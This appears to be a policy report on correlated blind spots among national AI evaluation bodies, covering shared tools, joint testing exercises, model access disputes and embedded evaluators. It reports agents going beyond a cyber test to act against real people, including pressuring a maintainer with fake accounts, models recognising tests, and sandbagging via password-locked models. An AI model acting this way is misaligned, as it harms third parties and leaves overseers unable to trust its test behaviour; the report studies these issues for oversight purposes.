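In one test, combining evaluators from different makers did little to keep them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. Two models from the same family had an error correlation of 0.36, and two from different families 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%. These figures come from a simple classifier that reads a model's verdict from its internal activity. With a second kind of classifier, the share was slightly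 higher for different families, at 8.9% instead of 8.4%.

The share of false claims that both evaluators accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so choosing a good pair could greatly reduce shared mistakes. Accuracy was the better guide for choosing one. Reading internal activity instead of written answers also reduced joint errors, from 13.3% to 9.1%. This reduction came entirely from greater accuracy, as the errors were no less correlated.

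Using different methods looks more promising than using different makers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and had AI reviewers look for them. This task is more like a national body's work than a multiple-choice test, because the reviewers had to find faults that nobody had pointed out. The team measured overlap on the 15 astrophysics papers and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of reviewers.

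Two of the best reviewers there were Skepthical, which fetches and reads the papers an article cites, and a version of the coding agent Claude Code, which writes and runs programs to check the numbers. Their correlation was 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 on errors in citations and on errors in numbers. The table combines these correlations with each reviewer's miss rate, using the earlier formula for two bodies.

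| Planted errors | Skepthical misses | Claude Code misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 29% | 39% | 11% | 17% |
| Citations | 53% | 73% | 39% | 40% |
| Numbers | 20% | 9% | 2% | 2% |

Claude Code worked from Skepthical's instructions, and both systems used Claude Opus 4.7, although Skepthical also used other models. Even so, their mistakes in these two categories were almost independent. The correlations are rough because there were only 45 planted errors of each type, but they suggest that sharing a model does less harm when each system checks its conclusions in a different way.

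The two reviewers in the citation row were almost independent, but together they still missed 40% of the errors because neither was very good at finding them.

### Many investigators on one problem

Running the same investigator many times can also help. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a test in which an AI investigator tried to uncover a goal that a model had been trained to pursue and keep secret. Working alone, the investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck to an early theory. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

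Four fully independent investigators, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The comparison is only approximate, because the pooled system had to settle on an answer as well as find it. Still, it shows that copies of one investigator can be worth having if they go wrong in different places. Most attempts to find the hidden goal failed, but another attempt still had a chance, as with the circle in the programming experiment.

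Anthropic's researchers caution that they had used the same challenge while developing the investigator, which may have raised its score, and that faults researchers implant may not resemble those that arise on their own. The 42% also comes from a single hidden goal, so it doesn't measure how often pooling would help with other faults.

Results from two other agents in the same project suggest that some faults are much harder to find than others. One agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and in 88% of its attempts the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, where further attempts by the same agent might add little. The second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts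 it produced.

Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. If several teams each investigated all of them independently and published what they missed, researchers could measure how much their misses overlap across many hidden behaviours instead of one.

### What carries over to national bodies

These findings apply most directly where a body leaves part of the work to an AI model, as some institutes do when grading test results. Two bodies that use graders from different companies shouldn't assume their grades are independent. In Kohli's panel, models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies, and the most similar pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a grader may also be too generous to a tested model that resembles it. If several bodies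 use similar graders, they may all be too generous to the same model. The exact numbers will have changed, because both studies used models that are now well out of date.

For human judgements, there is evidence only by analogy. The closest comparison is with the students of 1986, who were writing a program rather than investigating someone else's. Combining people with machines doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast cancer screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

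National bodies could make the same mistakes less or more often than the evaluators in these experiments. The students and the AI models all worked on the same complete set of cases, while each body chooses what to test, so two bodies may test different things. But Knight and Leveson kept their students from communicating, while national bodies meet, write guidance together and depend on the same developers for access. The correlation of 0.375 in the earlier examples is close to Kohli's 0.39, so it is a reasonable guess for two national bodies, though only a guess.

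The researchers in these experiments also had a way of knowing the right answer, which no national body has. Ron and colleagues had a reference program, and Anthropic's researchers had planted the hidden goal themselves. When every national body misses a danger, their reports look the same as if the model were safe.

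## Shared tools, standards and tests

National bodies have no set of correct answers to check their findings against, but several of them have tested the same AI models together and published the results of three such exercises. These results are the closest available measure of how far national evaluators agree. However, the bodies designed the exercises to align their methods, not to find out whether they miss the same dangers. Any evidence about the bodies' independence is therefore incidental, and interpreting it requires knowing what they already share.

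### What the bodies have in common

UK AISI wrote Inspect, open-source software that puts a test's questions to a model, handles errors and records what the model does. Singapore has a similar program called Moonshot. Both include many public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Running a benchmark in Inspect standardises both the questions and how testers run them, so a new body that adopts the two also inherits any faults they contain.

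Many tests also need a grader, because a simple program can't tell whether a long answer is dangerous. Evaluators often use another AI model as the grader and give it written instructions on what to look for. Bodies that use the same grader and instructions share one standard for what counts as a bad answer. Even different graders make many of the same mistakes, as the nine in Kohli's panel did.

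The bodies also share written advice. The American centre drafted NIST AI 800-2, which sets out practices for testing language models on benchmarks, and invited comments until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes adoption as voluntary and lists the aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility. The Network published its first guidance on 24 July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

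That guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on the American draft and refers readers to it at almost every step. In February NIST had already written that the members' early consensus reflected many of the American centre's own efforts. NIST has an interest in taking the credit, but the guidance's references support its claim, and much of the advice that ten members now share comes from one agency.

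The guidance standardises procedure. Evaluators should score every model by the same criteria, keep full records and report how uncertain their results are. They should use part of a benchmark, typically 70–80%, to find the best instructions for a model, then take the final score from questions they haven't looked at. The members set no pass mark and required no particular test. They also left out agents, attacks on safeguards, building new tests and interpreting results. They wrote mainly for outside evaluators who work for governments and businesses, so the guidance doesn't determine how the national bodies themselves examine a model.

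One recommendation is that evaluators compare their early results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences. This is a good way to find a broken set-up, but testers who look for mistakes only when their results differ will miss the mistakes they share with the developer or other testers.

### The 2024 pilot

The first exercise shows how useful such comparisons can be. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, using both Moonshot and Inspect. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether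 the model makes up an answer.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0 score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, Singapore at first recorded nearly three times as many wrong answers as the United States. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. The model was better at maths than Singapore's first score suggested, and the score might have gone uncorrected if Singapore had tested alone.

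The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and got a score more than nine points higher than Britain's. If the three had agreed on basic instructions beforehand, their scores would probably all have been in the seventies, and they would have had no reason to suspect that the model could do better. In a test for a dangerous skill, the highest score would matter most, because an attacker can improve the instructions too.

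Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the instructions were all in English, so the scores may understate what the model can do in other languages. The members concluded that native speakers should help, and made languages the subject of their next exercise.

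### The multilingual exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of that exercise, which the members first summarised in February 2025. They tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The 699 prompts, taken from public benchmarks, covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, though some languages were tested on only part of the set.

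Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, chose the AI grader and wrote the guide for human annotators. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing setups. The other members mostly translated prompts and judged answers in their own languages. On average, the annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

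The AI grader disagreed with the annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages the figure was 5% or less. These rates are a poor measure of how many harmful answers the grader missed, because most answers were harmless and a grader that approved nearly everything would still agree with the annotators most of the time.

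The Japanese team published counts from which a grader's miss rate can be calculated. On one benchmark, its annotators judged 111 of 800 answers unacceptable. The grader had passed 59 of those 111, a miss rate of 53%, although these errors made up only 7% of all the answers. It did not reject any answers the annotators had accepted. The team considered the grader promising as a screening tool, but a screening tool that misses about half of the unacceptable answers is not much use by itself.

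Across the languages, the grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a model explained how to run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The grader rated the answer acceptable because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought it helped the user run the test. Ten bodies relying on this grader would all have passed such answers.

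The human verdicts weren't fully reliable either. Annotators could see the grader's decisions, which may have swayed them and made the disagreement look smaller than it was. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Only one person annotated the Telugu answers.

Translation and local law changed what some of the prompts tested. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", a much more innocent request. Canada's annotators, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to test for piracy asked for something legal. Some of the Telugu prompts were translated from English translations of Japanese originals. Any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu, so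 matching results in two languages could reflect the same translator's error.

Britain led a separate cybersecurity test of Mistral Large. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and a French benchmark, with translations by Japan and Korea. This time the members agreed on the instructions in advance and used Inspect throughout. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time and made the results easier to compare. Standardizing the test was a reasonable response to the pilot, but it also removed the kind of variation that had exposed Singapore's error and shown how much better the American instructions worked.

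### The agent exercise

The third exercise took place in 2025 without the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the other nine members tested AI agents. One part, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay from the earlier list and adding Hindi. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Singapore again ran the main tests, on Moonshot, while France tried another model and different grading instructions, and Korea varied the models' size and settings.

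An agent passed a task if it behaved safely. Model A, the larger of the two, passed 46% of tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23% on average, and between 14% and 35% depending on the language. Some of these failures were due to incompetence, since a technical failure could count against an agent, and in English agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low pass rate is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it seems. A more capable agent might also do more harm when it misbehaves.

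Two AI graders took part this time, and the organisers kept their verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human annotators. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one grader disagreed with the annotators on about 23% of tasks on average (15–36% depending on the language), and the other on about 28% (23–41%). The graders were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the annotators in Mandarin. In one case, a grader noted that an agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

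Both graders tended to disagree with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A second grader is meant to make up for the weaknesses of the first, but these two tended to be weak in the same languages.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings. Results did not change significantly when testers reworded the instructions, removed one of the agent's tools, or doubled the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop. One model did worse when testers made its output more random. (It is Model E in the paper's main analysis but Model F in UK AISI's summary.) The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any of these settings.

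Agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that these tasks were still solvable, but that the faults may have lowered success rates. All three bodies used a version of Cybench built by the American centre, which wasn't taking part. A fault in a shared environment makes a model look less capable to every body that tests it there, so their results agree and comparing them can't reveal the fault.

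Nine members signed this exercise, but they did not carry out nine separate evaluations. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. They found no sign that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the exercises. They also note that grading was least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the grading tools, though they don't claim a causal link.

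Each institute mostly judged answers in its own languages, so two bodies seldom gave the separate verdicts on the same answers that are needed to calculate how far their misses overlap. There were exceptions. For example, Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English annotations, but checking another institute's annotations is different from judging the answers without having seen them. The exercises show that evaluators' results can differ a lot when their methods do. They can't show how often national bodies would miss the same danger, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise that might.

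### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same in a test as it does elsewhere. That assumption may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Such a model might refuse a harmful request that it would fulfil for an ordinary user. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to report any sign of awareness in what a model writes, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

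In the English runs of the agent exercise, Model A appeared to detect at least twice that it was in a simulation, and Model B at least five times. One agent invented a person and applied for a US social security number in that person's name, then added that it was crucial to use such simulations responsibly. Unrealistic tools revealed that some of the tests were simulated, but this agent seems to have detected the simulation from something else.

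Shared tests could turn this into a common-cause failure. If a model recognises a well-known benchmark in London, it will probably recognise it in Seoul and Nairobi too, and behave well in all three. Dangers missed this way would be part of γ, the share of dangers hidden from every body at once in the common-cause model. Models are especially likely to recognise public benchmarks, because the questions can end up in their training data. None of the joint exercises measured whether a model recognised the same test in several countries, so this mechanism is plausible but unquantified.

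UK AISI's incident of July 2026 was almost the reverse of what this argument describes, though it is sometimes cited in it. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents went beyond the test in 10 of those runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

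The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI describes these choices as common practice among evaluators of advanced models. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Other evaluators who followed the same practice may have taken the same risk.

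In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

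In the original incident, then, the model may have taken real people for part of a test, though UK AISI could not be certain what it believed at the time. The incident shows that a model's remarks about being in a simulation are a poor guide to how seriously to take its behaviour, but because of this uncertainty it does not prove that models hide dangers by behaving well in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. If all oversight bodies instead dismissed such behaviour as play-acting, they would all miss the same warnings.

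*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic, counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, matching UK AISI's figures. Having a second team read the same transcripts is a useful check on the first team's interpretation, but it can't show what the model would have done in a different test.

### Sharing a standard or sharing a test

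Faults spread through shared tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. Each time, the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. One outside partner had built all four tests. A supplier that built tests for several governments could pass on its mistakes in the same way.

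However, evaluators who build everything themselves make more mistakes of their own. To see how the two effects trade off, suppose that bodies using their own methods each miss half of all dangers, independently of one another. If they use common methods instead, a shared flaw hides 15% of dangers from all of them, but each body misses only 20% of the rest.

| Number of bodies | All miss, with their own methods | All miss, with common methods |
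|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 18% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15.0% |

The common methods are clearly better for one or two bodies, but with three or more, the shared flaw outweighs the gain in competence. These figures are invented, and they make homemade methods look better than they are, because separate teams also tend to fail on the same hard cases. With realistic overlap, homemade methods would be better only with more than three bodies. Still, each government can be right to adopt the best available tool even if the group as a whole ends up with a permanent gap.

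Oversight bodies can share a minimum standard without sharing the whole test. A minimum standard might require them to check AI graders against human judgement, read the transcripts of failed attempts and report their settings. These rules would have helped with most of the errors in the joint exercises, and two bodies could follow all of them while looking for different dangers in different ways. Using the same tasks, instructions, environment and grader makes results easiest to compare, but it also makes the bodies most likely to miss the same dangers.

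The Network's guidance is much closer to a minimum standard. The Network asks evaluators to score all models in a comparison with the same grader, but it doesn't ask every country to use that grader, and it suggests using several. Convenience is the bigger risk, because the guidance covers only existing tests, and Inspect and Moonshot supply them ready to run. A new institute with a small budget could easily end up using the same whole test as everybody else without anyone deciding that it should. The Network's members warn that automation can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. If all the institutes automate, they may all neglect the dangers that are hard to score.

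Keeping a test secret makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but countries that all used the same secret test would still share its gaps. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new American programme that tests models on data they can't have seen before, starting with models that interpret images.

The Canadian institute's proposal to publish methods but withhold sensitive test data might do more for independence, because another body could copy the procedure but would have to write its own questions. According to the AI Security Institute, the proposal's purpose is to prevent misuse and keep the data out of models' training. The other body's results would lose some comparability, which it could recover by also running a small common test, much as Britain, the EU and Australia ran one baseline before trying their own variations.

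## Who gets to see the model

A body that writes its own tests still needs a model to run them on. Anyone can download some models, including those the national bodies used in their first joint exercises. But the most capable models mostly run on their developers' computers, and outsiders can test them before release only if the developer agrees. Several of those developers are American, so the US government can also block access.

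Refusals do much less damage when the bodies don't all depend on the same permission. A refusal that shuts out every body at once works like the shared cause in the earlier calculations. Suppose ten bodies each miss 40% of the dangers they look for, independently, and one government keeps one model in ten from all of them. If dangers are equally common in all models, about 10% go undetected before release, nearly all of them in the withheld models, where an eleventh body would not help. Now suppose each body needs permission from a different authority, and each authority refuses one model in ten independently of the others. Each body sees as many models as before, but only about 0.04% of dangers escape all ten.

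### The access dispute of 2026

Early in 2026, UK AISI could usually test leading models before release, though it had no legal right to do so. In April it published its evaluation of a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

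European Union institutions had more trouble getting access. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA was about to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for the model.

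On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Foreign users lost access. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. An order against foreign users affects testers in Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore as much as those in London and Brussels. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued that the EU was waiting for access to models that threatened its own infrastructure, and that the United States had shown it could block access overnight.

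On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received this one. British officials privately feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It added that AI's risks cross borders and "no country can tackle them alone". Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations, which also excluded the Asian institutes.

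ENISA began testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra that month, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It did not get Mythos 5.1, with which Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5. The AI Office's new powers may have helped ENISA get access, but Anthropic had reportedly agreed to provide it two months before those powers took effect.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that the developers were American companies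 and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report the next day, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but partners had been using Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to.

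How much this mattered depended on the model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. British testers could use those models like any other customer, but by then attackers could too. The testers could not get Mythos 5.1 this way, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners.

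A reasonable argument for the American policy is that every body with sensitive access could leak something, so adding bodies raises the risk even when it hardly improves detection. If each body had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, ten bodies would have almost a 10% chance of at least one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers leaks unlikely and argues that developers can manage the risk, for example by letting evaluators work through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. This makes the model harder to steal, but it can't stop a tester from leaking a way around its safeguards.

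Letting the Americans go first also has a drawback. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. When only one body can examine a model, it matters a great deal whether that body is the one most likely to find dangers.

### What each kind of access can reveal

A developer that says it has given an oversight body access may have provided anything from a login to a desk in its offices. The table lists five kinds of access, each of which can reveal faults that the others may not.

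| What the body can use | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The public version | Safeguards that fail for ordinary users, though only after release |
| A version without safeguards | Dangerous skills that refusals and filters normally hide |
| The model's internals | Hidden skills and behaviour that do not appear in its answers |
| Training data and internal test results | Dangerous material the model has learned from; mistakes in the developer's own tests |
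| Records of internal use before release | Incidents inside the company; gaps in its monitoring |

If the public version of a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the request. Usage limits may also prevent them from making enough attempts for reliable statistics. A version without safeguards solves the first problem, but testers still have to think of the right requests, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

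Oversight bodies with access to a model's internals can also study the activity inside it while it answers, or train it further to bring out skills it has not shown. Details of the training data can help them decide what to test. If a developer discloses how much of its data deals with dangerous biology, for instance, a body can design tests for what the model probably learned.

Testing a finished model can't reveal what an unfinished version already did inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, had an interest in saying so because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator (one that works inside a developer), but its point about timing is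 hard to dispute. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and no test of the model itself can check those.

Outside overseers usually get only shallow access to a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an external regulator as its standard example of an investigator who sees only a model's inputs and outputs unless the company cooperates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this access often depends on the developer's discretion. If ten bodies all have the same shallow access, they will all miss a fault that shows only in the model's internals, however different their tests are.

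Short access periods also make the bodies' tests more alike, as well as less thorough. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and have to rely on public benchmarks and shared tools. They report that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But a longer period also gives the developer more time to change the model before release.

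### An experiment with hidden abilities

An experiment by UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI shows how much the kind of access can matter. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. A red team trained five models. Some did worse than they could on certain tests unless the request contained a password. The rest were harmless, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

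A blue team of three or four people tried to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. For the first 160 person-hours, the team could read transcripts, try different instructions and monitor the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged every harmless model to be sandbagging. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like real failures. Monitoring internal activity correctly flagged one of them, but the harmless models' unusual behavior also set off false alarms.

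The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. The team still misjudged most of the five models, partly because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too.

Training a model was better at bringing out hidden ability than at proving that the model had hidden it. That may be enough for a national body, because a model that can attack a power station is equally dangerous whether it concealed the skill or the testers prompted it badly. But bodies that can't train a model could all mistake the same feigned weakness for real weakness.

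The experiment had only one blue team and a few models, so it can't show how often this would happen. The red team also created the sandbagging deliberately, using passwords. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that learned to hide their abilities in some other way might be easier or harder to catch, and might respond less readily to training.

### Many readers of one report

A body that can't examine a model can still read the developer's safety report. Suppose one model in ten has a certain danger, and the developer's report would omit it 30% of the time. A body that reads the report carefully and finds no sign of the danger can lower its estimate of the risk from 10% to about 3%. If nine other bodies read the same report just as carefully, the estimate should stay at 3%, because they have no new evidence. A minister who mistook the ten verdicts for independent evidence would put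 the risk at less than one in a million.

Governments made a similar mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German officials passed his reports to the Americans, who did not get to question him until after the invasion. The claim also reached British assessments. Several countries appeared to know about the laboratories, but almost all the American information on them came from him alone. In 2005 a US presidential commission concluded that he had made up his account.

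Even honest safety reports can create the same dependence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If Anthropic had left an important fact out of its report, these reviewers would not have had it, and neither would anyone else who worked only from that report.

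METR had far more evidence when it reviewed the same report's section on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviews show that an outside evaluator with evidence of its own can accept a company's main conclusion and still dispute an important part of the reasoning. Because the two reviews covered different risks, we can't tell from them how much the extra data changed METR's judgement.

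Other bodies can't easily check that evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. If ten governments cited this assessment, they would all be relying on one team's reading of material they had not seen. METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. A second team with access might well have read it differently, so its review would have added something even without new data.

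### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Earlier that year, between mid-February and mid-March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic announced what it calls employee-like access for METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received workspace and company equipment, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.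 Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and it set its rules and chose METR voluntarily.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, and gave each a different job:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It has six people at the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
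- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
- Goodfire studies the models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

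Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

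Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators who hear only from staff the company has approved may all get the same account of what went wrong.

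Because the four organisations have different jobs, they check for more kinds of fault than four copies of one team would. But few faults will be checked by more than one of them. METR also works at both companies, so a weakness in its methods could cause it to miss the same kind of fault at each.

These evaluators can see much more than national bodies usually do, including how models behave during training and inside the company. But they depend on the developer's consent, as UK AISI does. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has a legal right to obtain a model, but the law does not guarantee that it will see enough. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic querying and a little technical information could qualify for a minor update or a low-risk model, while high-stakes decisions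 may require full access to the internals.

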